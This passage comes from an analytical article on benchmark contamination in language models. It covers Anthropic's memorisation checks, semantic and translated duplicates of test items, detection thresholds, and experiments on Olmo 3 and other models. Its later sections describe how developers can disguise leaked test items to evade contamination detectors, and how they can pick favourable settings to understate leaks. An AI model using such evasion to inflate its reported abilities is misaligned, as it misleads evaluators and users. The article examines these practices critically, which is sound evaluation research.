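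Anthropic first says that memorisation "is not a primary explanation" for the improvement, and later that it "does not explain" the improvement. The evidence supports the first, weaker claim, but the second is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own suggestion that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder problems.

### CharXiv, MMMU-Pro and BrowseComp

Anthropic handled three other leaked benchmarks differently, without a sweep.

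CharXiv Reasoning is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered out training images that matched the benchmark's, but it searched the pre-training data for items with distinctive answers and confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were there as text. It then rewrote 100 items by hand, changing the question or the image so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, and Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

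This check needs no detector, but it works only if the two versions are equally hard. Since all three models did better on the rewritten version, it was probably somewhat easier. If it was eight points easier and memorisation had added five points to a model's original score, the model would still have scored three points higher on the rewritten version. The sample is also small: at an accuracy of about 86%, the difference between two independent sets of 100 questions would have a standard error of about five points. The result makes a very large effect from memorisation unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

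MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images from sources such as exams and textbooks, was harder to rewrite. Anthropic found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in the training data, mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and document collections. It could have rewritten the few questions about charts, but those would not have represented the rest, so it left the benchmark out of the card and explained why. This avoids publishing a score that nobody could interpret, but readers must take the decision on trust. Publishing the score with a warning would have let them see that Anthropic was not leaving out a poor result.

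For BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, Anthropic reported the score alongside a rough measure of contamination. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with web search and other tools, and 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning. It reached some of the correct answers in the second test by reasoning from general knowledge in long responses. Among responses of 5,000 tokens or fewer, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers "likely a better upper bound" on memorisation.

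It may be a good estimate, but it is not a strict upper bound. A model could have memorized an answer and still write a long response, or recall the answer only after a search result provides a clue. Conversely, a short correct answer may come from ordinary knowledge.

Even if 15.1% of the answers were memorised, the score would not be 15.1 points too high, because the model could have found many of them by searching. Suppose that it gets every memorised question right and that the questions are all equally hard to research. Its accuracy on the others is then

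*(86.9 − 15.1) ÷ (100 − 15.1) ≈ 84.6%*

On these assumptions, memorisation added about 2.3 points. If the memorised share were 24.0%, it would have added about 4.1 points. Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on the same benchmark, 3.2 points behind, so memorisation could account for most or all of the lead if Opus 4.6 had memorised nothing. Opus 4.6 probably had memorised some answers too, but the card doesn't include its score without tools. Anthropic describes the improvement in accuracy as modest.

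### Later system cards

Two months after the sweep, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported scores for Mythos 5 of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on Pro. It refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for memorisation screening. The April sweep covered that earlier model, and its result need not hold for a successor, which may have had different training data and may memorise more. The June card also reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 on BrowseComp but does not repeat the no-tools check.

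Anthropic's description of SWE-bench Pro became more careful. In April, it said the benchmark had "no public ground-truth leakage", in the same card that reported signs of memorisation on it. In June, it wrote "reduced" instead of "no".

By September, the company had replaced several of the leaked benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 leaves out SWE-bench Verified, CharXiv and BrowseComp. It keeps SWE-bench Pro, on which Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%, but doesn't mention memorisation screening when reporting that result. It also adds DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination.

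Developers don't need a detector or a threshold if the test problems are newer than the model's training data. ArXivMath is a monthly benchmark of mathematics problems drawn from papers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on problems from papers posted in March and April 2026, and chose those months to avoid contamination. It tested Mythos 5.1 on the June problems, but that model's training data also ran into June. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools. Anthropic warns that some contamination "cannot be ruled out", because it had not checked whether the papers' abstracts were in the training data.

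## Paraphrased, translated and equivalent test items

The retyped bakery problem was a mild case of rewording, since it kept ten words of the original in a row. A rewording can share far less:

> On Monday a baker sold 48 loaves, and on Tuesday only half that many. What was the total over the two days?

This version still has the answer 72, but it shares no run of more than two words with the original, so a search for matching text will not find it at any sensible setting. Researchers call this a semantic duplicate, meaning a training example that is equivalent in content to a benchmark item but worded differently.

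### From a copy to a different problem

A model that memorised the reworded problem and its answer could solve the original without doing any arithmetic, so training on the reworded problem is almost certainly contamination. The same is true of a Spanish translation, even though it might share only the number 48 with the original.

In tests of knowledge, contamination is hard to distinguish from legitimate learning. MMLU asks what meat is in a traditional Reuben sandwich. FLAN, a collection of fine-tuning data, has a passage describing the sandwich, followed by nearly the same question. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) count this as a leak in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. But a model could have learned the same fact from a cookbook, and MMLU is supposed to measure such knowledge.

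In programming benchmarks, a duplicate of a test problem may be in another programming language. One MBPP problem requires a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and Olmo 3's training data contains a C-style function for the same task. Spiesberger and colleagues class the two as equivalent. The C version has a bug, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. A model could learn only the formula from it, which any geometry textbook also gives.

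Two problems can have different numbers and answers but the same solution method. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test problem about Emil, who is 19 and at 24 will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. A similar GSM8K problem has Diane, who is 16 and at 30 will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages, which is 50 in the first problem and 47 in the second. Memorising the steps for one problem helps with the other, although memorising the answer does not. The researchers left open whether this kind of similarity counts as contamination.

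Two problems that look unrelated can also have the same solution. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Olmo 3's data includes the exercise of finding the run of numbers with the largest sum. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 becomes +1 and each 1 becomes −1, but solving the MBPP problem this way still requires finding that conversion. Spiesberger and colleagues count this pair too.

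Under their functional definition, a training example duplicates a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, wherever the example came from. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), points out that people can reinvent a problem independently. The Olmo 3 team counts only text that derives from a benchmark, and *IronLLM* excludes examples that are "semantically related but independently constructed". *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition based on effect, under which a model is contaminated if it has gained knowledge of the test that does not generalise. The sphere function is a duplicate by the functional definition but probably not by origin, and only an experiment could show whether training on it contaminates a model by the effect-based definition.

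### Training on reworded and translated tests

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 how much training on reworded test items could affect scores. They had a language model rewrite the items of three benchmarks, kept versions that text matching did not catch, and fine-tuned open models on them. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter models' scores on the original items.

| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded items | After training on translated items |
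|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | Not tested |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C), 67.1 (five programming languages) |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. These experiments show what is possible, but they don't show what typically happens when contamination is accidental. For MMLU, the team trained for 16 passes over the reworded test set, which is far more exposure than a few stray web pages would give.

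The team also found reworded test items in real datasets. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. One is to sum the numbers from 1 to *n*, an exercise so common that the model may not have copied it from HumanEval. In MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics training data, the team found reworded versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems.

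Yao and colleagues had Llama 3 8B translate three multiple-choice benchmarks into seven languages. They then trained two models for 36 passes on one translated test set at a time, and tested them in English.

| Benchmark | Model | Clean | Trained on the English test | Trained on a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 63.8 | 98.0 | 65.3–80.6 |
| MMLU | Qwen1.5 7B | 60.1 | 97.9 | 62.0–77.5 |
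| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3 8B | 60.8 | 91.6 | 46.2–79.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen1.5 7B | 64.2 | 97.0 | 52.6–84.0 |
| MathQA | Llama 3 8B | 42.0 | 97.8 | 81.7–95.1 |
| MathQA | Qwen1.5 7B | 39.0 | 95.6 | 77.0–90.4 |

The effect was largest on MathQA, where most answer options are numbers and so don't change in translation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, half of the 14 translated leaks lowered the English score. The researchers suspect that poor translations were the cause.

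Three existing tests for memorised wording flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations, no more than would be expected by chance. The team therefore devised its own test, which replaces each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This should make the questions easier, because most of the new options are unrelated to the question. The clean Llama 3 improved from 63.8 to 90.1 on MMLU, while the versions trained on translations of MMLU lost 9 to 43 points, apparently because they recognised every option as a correct answer.

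The test is less convincing on models whose training history outsiders don't know. It flagged Microsoft's Phi-2 as suspicious because the model's MMLU score rose by only 1.2 points. But Phi-2 had scored 23.8% on the original questions, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may simply have failed to handle the format.

*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) fine-tuned four small models on English questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test items in Arabic. All four models scored higher on the English MMLU as the share of test items increased. Mistral 7B, for example, rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model reads the answer in a supplied passage, and Mistral's score fell sharply at 100%. Some of the MMLU gain may have come from practice at multiple-choice questions, because models trained on more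 test items also got more of that practice, and no condition used unrelated Arabic questions instead. This is most likely for Gemma, which started at 22.0%, below the rate expected from guessing.

Leaks across languages also occur outside deliberate experiments. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examines Bloomz, a multilingual model whose documented fine-tuning data includes FLORES, a benchmark with the same sentences in many languages. Once the model has learned a sentence as the correct translation from one language, it scores better when it must produce that sentence from another language, even if it never trained on that language pair. The damage can be greatest for languages with few tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) notes that some languages have only one translated benchmark, so one leak can invalidate all the evidence about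 a model's ability in that language.

### Searching by meaning brings new thresholds

To find semantic duplicates, developers usually start with embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the texts' meanings. They compare two vectors **a** and **b** by their cosine similarity:

*similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)*

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The developer has to choose a cut-off, and Yang and colleagues found that no single value suited every subject. At 0.8, the search could pick out reworded questions in abstract algebra but missed many in sociology. At 0.4, it wrongly flagged many algebra questions, which all resemble one another.

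The choice of embedding model matters as much. The team tested detectors on 100 reworded or translated pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. At a cut-off of 0.5, one multilingual model flagged almost every Chinese translation of the US history questions but only about six of the 100 English rewordings. An English model flagged most of the rewordings and none of the translations.

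Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the closest training examples and had GPT-4 decide whether each was a rewording. On the same pairs, this detector scored at least 0.94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed leaks and false alarms. But random pairs are easy to reject. Problems that are similar but not the same are harder to classify, and the result depends on what the developer tells the judging model to count as a rewording.

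In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA instructs its judge to count "method leakage" as contamination, along with copied questions and answers. The judge also rates the severity of each case, and NVIDIA removes only the samples rated as severely contaminated. NVIDIA tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, ranging from misspelled copies to translations and abstract restatements. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It wrongly flagged only one unrelated text. Some of the misses may not be errors, since a sufficiently abstract restatement is no longer clearly the same question.

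*IronLLM* uses a similarity cut-off of 0.8 to select pairs for review by a judge and then a person. Spiesberger and colleagues found almost no semantic duplicates below a similarity of 0.35, while 60–85% of pairs above 0.8 were duplicates. They considered 0.5 to 0.6 the practical range for a cut-off. Similarities from different embedding models are not directly comparable, but with the model they used, a cut-off of 0.8 would prevent many duplicates from reaching the judge.

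Another setting is the number of training examples checked against each test item. Yang and colleagues reported results from checking only the closest one. When Spiesberger and colleagues did the same for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they found duplicates for 28.4% of the problems. When they checked the 100 closest examples from each dataset, they found duplicates for 75.9%.

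### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's training data because its developers publish it. They embedded a 1% sample of the base model's data and all the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each benchmark item, they drew candidate matches from the most similar 0.1% of examples in each of five datasets. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the pairs and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck those that Flash flagged.

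All the MBPP problems and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate. The team also sorted a sample of the duplicate pairs by type.

| Relation of the training example to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
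| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs are copies, rewordings or translations, which almost everyone would accept as contamination. Most of the others are different problems whose solution carries over. The headline figures therefore depend heavily on the functional definition, and the judge applied it loosely. For CodeForces, it was told to count a pair as related if the problems shared a key insight or if the training problem solved a significant part of the test problem, though neither is enough to solve the whole test problem.

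The team calls its figures lower bounds because it searched only a small sample of the pre-training data and its judge missed 30% of the CodeForces examples that a person had labelled as more general problems. But false duplicates add up when a judge examines many candidates. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, the chance of at least one false duplicate after 100 candidates would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the manual check for CodeForces, the judge wrongly flagged none of the 46 pairs that were unrelated or only loosely related, but a sample that small could easily miss a 1% error rate. The second judge should have removed some false duplicates, though the paper gives no error rate for it.

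The MBPP result is firmer. For about 90% of its problems, the closest match was already a duplicate. This is unsurprising for a benchmark of beginners' exercises, such as reversing the vowels in a word or picking out the even numbers in a list.

The team then applied published decontamination procedures to the duplicate pairs it had found.

| Procedure | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
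|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All procedures tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The combined row also includes standard tools for finding near-identical documents and copied code. These rates are weak evidence of how well the procedures find ordinary copies, because the Olmo 3 team had already filtered part of its data, which removed some of the easiest pairs to find. Most of the remaining pairs have little text in common, so no text-matching rule could find them.

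The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers reported scores, in the model's reinforcement-learning data. Among puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. Text matching is good at finding exact copies, so either nobody had checked that data for ZebraLogic or the check had gone wrong. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

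It is unclear how much the copies helped. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think direct training on the puzzles probably caused the rise. But the score had risen more in the previous stage, from 18% to 28.4%, and they found no copies there.

### Gains on items with no duplicate

Training on duplicates of some test items may also raise a model's scores on other items in the benchmark. To measure this, the team split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. If scores rose on both halves but not on the control, the team called this "shallow generalization", meaning that the model had improved on the benchmark but not on similar tasks.

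For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, the team generated new stories from the logical outlines of the originals. For ZebraLogic, it reworded the puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, it reworded the tasks and wrote alternative solutions. "Before" in the table is Olmo 3's score without the extra training.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Control, before and after |
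|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | All three changes | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1, 50.4 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
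| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

Training on half of the MuSR mysteries improved scores on the other half just as much. On ZebraLogic, training on semantic duplicates barely helped, and duplicates with all three changes lowered the score by almost nine points. The researchers tentatively suggest that so many changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. ZebraLogic is also poorly suited to measuring gains on new items, because many puzzles in the held-out half were already in Olmo 3's training data.

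The claim that the gains do not spread to similar tasks rests on weak controls. On True Detective, the control for MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%, so the mysteries may have been too hard for any improvement to show. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, tests science knowledge instead of logic. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is the closest match, and the score on it rose almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates. The team acknowledges these limits and recommends controls on which a model scores well above chance.

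The team also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training examples most similar to each benchmark. This did not raise scores much on any benchmark, and the team concludes that topical similarity alone does not explain the gains. But for MuSR, the search had found nothing resembling a murder mystery, so the comparison does not show whether any well-made mystery would have helped.

### A more realistic dose

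Among the 0.1% of training examples most similar to each MBPP test item, about 40% were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The team applied this rate to MuSR, for which it found no natural duplicates in the data it searched. It fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries.

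After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates scored higher on the other 125 mysteries than those trained on ordinary examples, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B. All three differences were statistically significant, but the Olmo result is the least secure. Olmo showed no difference after five passes, and more than half of its gap after ten arose because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse.

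This amount of contamination is realistic for MBPP, but less so for benchmarks in general. The team found only a few duplicates per problem in CodeForces. The rate of 4 in 10,000 is also per item. For the mysteries with no duplicates of their own, the relevant figure is the 5% of the training data that consisted of other mysteries. Each story has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and the base models started at 50–56%. They may have had to learn how to approach such a story at all, which would make large gains easier.

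### Why the clean subset fails

A text-matching search would miss most semantic duplicates, so the items they affect would stay in the clean subset and raise its score. The MuSR experiment shows that even a perfect search would not solve the problem. Suppose a developer correctly flags all 125 mysteries with duplicates and re-scores the model on the other 125. The table compares the resulting estimated performance gain (EPG) with the actual effect of the duplicates, calculated from the published scores after ten passes.

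| Model | Whole score, ordinary training | Whole score, with duplicates | Actual rise | Clean-subset score | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.8 | 65.9 | 14.1 | 62.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.7 | 71.3 | 11.6 | 68.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.8 | 76.2 | 13.4 | 74.7 | 1.5 |

The EPG shows only between a tenth and a quarter of the rise. Re-scoring assumes that duplicates leave the unflagged items unaffected, but here those items gained nearly as much as the flagged ones. If *c* is the share of items flagged, *g*₁ the gain on them and *g*₂ the gain on the rest, then for equally hard items

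*actual rise = c × g*₁ *+ (1 − c) × g*₂

*EPG = c × (g*₁ *− g*₂*)*

The EPG is zero when the two gains are equal, however large they are. It detects exact copies more easily, because training on them helps most with the copied items. When the team trained Qwen3 8B on exact copies instead, the actual rise was 22.7 points and the EPG would have been 16.8.

The method also fails on MBPP because, if every item has a semantic duplicate, flagging them all leaves no clean subset to score.

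### Learning from similar problems is what training is for

The rise in the last table is inflation only if the models did not really improve, and a developer could argue that they did. Programmers learn by writing many small functions, and we don't think less of their skill when an exam resembles their exercises. Similarly, if a model has learned to solve murder mysteries from other mysteries, its higher score is correct.

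Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want to cover every common task in training, and that models may be useful in practice even if their learning is largely shallow. But they argue that developers who take this approach should say openly that they have given up the usual separation between training and test data. They also doubt that covering many known tasks is equivalent to handling new ones. They conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but do not claim that the gains are illusory.

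Which side is right depends on what the developer uses the score to show. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems does not undermine a claim that a model can write short Python functions, and may even make it true, but it does weaken a claim that the model can solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. It also makes models harder to compare, since one trained on a benchmark's type of problem may outscore a more capable one that was not.

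One way to decide, based on Yao and colleagues' definition, is to check whether the gain carries over to other problems. In the MBPP experiment, exact copies raised the score by 17 points on the copied half of the items and by 2 on the other half, while the HumanEval score fell by 6, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised the scores on both halves and on HumanEval, which looks more like learning to program. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the smaller differences could be noise. The MuSR experiment could not distinguish learning from shallow generalisation because its control was too hard.

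Without an agreed definition, a developer can report very different contamination rates for the same data. *IronLLM* doesn't count independently written problems as contamination, and it still had a clean subset of MBPP. Its model scored 47.3 on that subset and 45.0 on the whole benchmark. Under the functional definition, the contamination rate would be 100% for a training set like Olmo 3's.

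## Honest error, favourable choice and deliberate evasion

Three developers could all truthfully report that the bakery problem is clean at *n* = 13. The first makes an honest error: its corpus contains the retyped forum post, and it uses 13-grams because OpenAI filtered GPT-3's data that way. The second makes a favourable choice. It has the same post, but it switched to 13-grams after 8-grams flagged the problem, and published only the later result. The third deliberately evades the search by training on a version of the problem that it disguised so that the search would find nothing.

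In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models Is (Too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) also sort developers by intent. They call a developer proactive if it takes sufficient measures against contamination, honest-but-negligent if it takes too few, and malicious if it deliberately trains on benchmark data. These categories describe what goes into the training data, so they leave out the developer that trains honestly and then measures the overlap in a way that favours its results, although choosing a favourable measure takes much less effort than evasion.

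### Mistakes that favour the developer

Many developers borrow their settings, as *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* did from PaLM and *SciLitLLM* did from GPT-4. Borrowing keeps developers from tuning a rule to their own results, though there are now enough published rules for them to choose between. But everyone who borrows a rule misses the same kinds of leak. Honest error is enough to explain why, as Singh and colleagues conclude, many prominent model releases underestimated the effect of contamination. Missed leaks shrink the estimated performance gain (EPG), so an innocent mistake usually makes the model look better.

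A leak can also be accidental even when it looks contrived. The developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model, built a dataset of reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. This is normally legitimate, because a benchmark's training questions are separate from its test questions. But GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, has no training questions, and its whole test set is on Hugging Face under the site's default label, "train". The developers' software selected data by that label, so the dataset included the entire test, reworded in English and machine-translated into German.

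The developers explain the mistake in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Their routine monitoring did not reveal it. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 in the later part of training, a gain of 11.1 points, compared with 18.3 on HumanEval. Outsiders found the leak by examining the published dataset.

Reworded test items in two languages could be a sign of deliberate evasion. But the same fault also let in three other benchmarks on which the developers report no scores. Someone trying to inflate the results would have had no reason to include those, which is the best evidence that the fault was an accident.

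The developers withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages without them for every model in the comparison. They now check each dataset against a list of approved parts, based on its original publication, and run an n-gram search on the final training mixture. The approved list addresses the cause of the leak, but the n-gram search would probably have missed it because the items were reworded.

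### Picking the best of 20 results

Singh and colleagues tried all 20 combinations of four values of *n* (8, 10, 13 and 20) and five minimum counts. They published the comparison, but a developer with the same 20 results could publish only the lowest EPG.

Suppose that the true EPG is the same at all 20 settings, and that each estimate has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That is about the standard error for a benchmark of 1,000 items when the model solves 70% of them and the test flags half. The average of the 20 estimates will be close to the true value, but the lowest will typically be below it by

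*1.87 × 1.5 ≈ 2.8 points*

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true EPG is 3 points, the developer can expect to find a setting that gives about 0.2.

Real settings are not independent. The model's answers stay the same, and the settings flag overlapping groups of items, since any item with a matching 10-gram also has a matching 8-gram. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of *ρ*, part of each error is common to all of them, and choosing between them cannot exploit that part. The expected shift is then

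*shift = m × σ × √(1 − ρ)*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of each error and *m* is the expected maximum for the number of settings tried. The table gives the shift in points for *σ* = 1.5.

| Correlation between settings | 5 settings | 20 settings | 100 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The correlation can be lower than one might expect. Suppose that a strict setting flags a share *a* of the items, and a looser one flags the same items and some others, for a total share *b*. If flagging has nothing to do with whether the model solves an item, the correlation between the two errors is

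*ρ = √[a(1 − b) ÷ b(1 − a)]*

For Llama 1 65B on PIQA, 33.8% of items have a match at *n* = 10 and 67.9% at *n* = 8, so the errors at these two settings have a correlation of about 0.49. Two settings that flag 5% and 10% of a benchmark agree on the labels of 95% of its items, but their errors have a correlation of only 0.69.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a similar gap when they studied selection among models. They compared five variants of one model on two benchmarks. Item by item, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46, because the smaller benchmark supplied most of the chance variation. (It rose to 0.92 when the researchers resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of single questions.)

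Yang and Chen ask how many variants a developer could have tested in private before its published lead loses statistical support. They use 27 as their reference case because Meta tested that many Llama 4 variants before one release. In their scenarios, 27 correlated variants raise the threshold for statistical significance as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders know neither the number of attempts nor the correlation between them, so the method gives a range of answers for different assumptions instead of one correction. Readers of a contamination analysis likewise don't know how many settings the developer tried.

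Chance is probably the smaller part of the problem, because the true EPG also differs between settings and usually shrinks as *n* rises above 8. A developer who knows this can choose a long n-gram from the start, without running alternatives that might later be discovered.

Honest error can also be hard to distinguish from favourable choice. A team may suspect a bug and change a setting if it finds a large effect, but stop if it finds none. Suppose the true EPG is 2 points and each analysis has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single analysis gives a result below 1 point about 25% of the time. A team that repeats the analysis whenever the result is higher, up to three analyses in all, gets a result below 1 point about 58% of the time, even if it has a sensible reason for each change of setting.

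### Leaving out benchmarks and training stages

A developer can make the same kind of choice among benchmarks. If leaks raise its scores by 10 points on four of 20 benchmarks and have no effect on the others, it can drop the four and accurately report no effect on the remaining 16. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication as common among model providers and notes that outside researchers have sometimes found lower scores than the developers reported. Developers can also choose which competitors to include, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out.

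However, a missing benchmark does not prove bad faith. Anthropic explained why it left out MMMU-Pro, but without that explanation, readers could not have told whether it was hiding a poor score.

Leaving a training stage unsearched can have the same effect. For example, searching only Olmo 3's pre-training data would have missed the ZebraLogic puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues found. OpenAI said it did not search GPT-4's human-feedback data because there was too little of it to matter. That is reasonable, but a developer trying to hide contamination could give the same reason.

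### An experiment in deliberate evasion

Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether a developer could cheat without detection. They trained five small models (up to about 8 billion parameters) on disguised items from half of each of four public benchmarks. Average scores on that half rose by 10 points at a lower dose and 13 at a higher one, and some models gained about 15. Scores on the other half rose by about 7 points, so here too even a perfectly chosen clean subset would have given an inflated score. At the higher dose, undisguised copies raised scores on the leaked half by 36 points, so disguising the items greatly reduced the gain.

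The team then ran seven tests for signs of memorisation in a model's outputs, setting each to flag 5% of unseen items by mistake. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best test caught about 40% of the undisguised items at the higher dose, but none caught more than 7.5% of the disguised ones, which is little better than guessing.

Another test failed partly because of its threshold. It gives a whole benchmark a score and reports contamination above 0.85. On GSM8K, undisguised copies raised the score from 0.14 to 0.82, so the threshold alone hid that leak. With disguised items the score was 0.12, lower than the original 0.14, so no sensible threshold would have helped.

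These results come from small models and public benchmarks, and the contamination was heavier than the researchers consider typical of accidental leaks. The detection tests date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment shows only that evasion is possible. Dekoninck and colleagues think it "possible that malicious actors are already exploiting similar vulnerabilities", but they identify no developer that has done so.

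They suspect that most developers are honest but negligent, mainly because the developers' reports describe no active decontamination. The omission is a rough guide at best, since their list includes Llama 3, and Meta did filter that model's post-training data.

### What is known about developers' intentions

There appears to be no documented case of a developer choosing contamination settings to hide a leak. That is only weak reassurance, because any evidence would be in unpublished trial runs and internal messages. The nearest documented cases involve other choices.

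One case concerns Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and criticised Meta throughout the interview, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account fits what reporters noticed at the time of the release. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, a blog post quoting TechCrunch, reports that the version of one Llama 4 model on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, appeared to differ from the version available to developers. A Meta executive responded to the coverage with a denial.

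*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the same site, also known as Chatbot Arena, had an undisclosed policy that let a small group of providers test many variants in private and release only the best.

The other case is FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation and agreed with its maker to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI then advertised o3's FrontierMath results. Only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the questions. This is evidence of an undisclosed conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

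Developers have a motive to inflate benchmark results, which influence which models customers choose and investors fund. But some developers have disclosed damaging results, and these disclosures are the most persuasive evidence of honesty when outsiders would probably never have discovered the problem. The coding company Cursor disclosed one that few people outside it and its partner, SpaceXAI, could have known about. In a note to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor reported that an old copy of its own code had accidentally gone into the training data of the model, which the two companies had trained together. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, so Cursor left that result out.

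Other disclosures were less damaging to the developer or less voluntary. When OpenAI reported leaks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published itself, it implicated two competitors' models as well as its own, so it was at no obvious disadvantage. The Soofi S developers confirmed their GPQA leak only after others had found it, though they then checked the rest of the dataset and disclosed three more affected benchmarks.

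Some developers have also made contamination look worse than they needed to. Meta did so with its thresholds for Llama 3, and *HRM-Text* did so by including both of its analyses. Spiesberger and colleagues say that AI companies have tried in good faith to remove copied test items.

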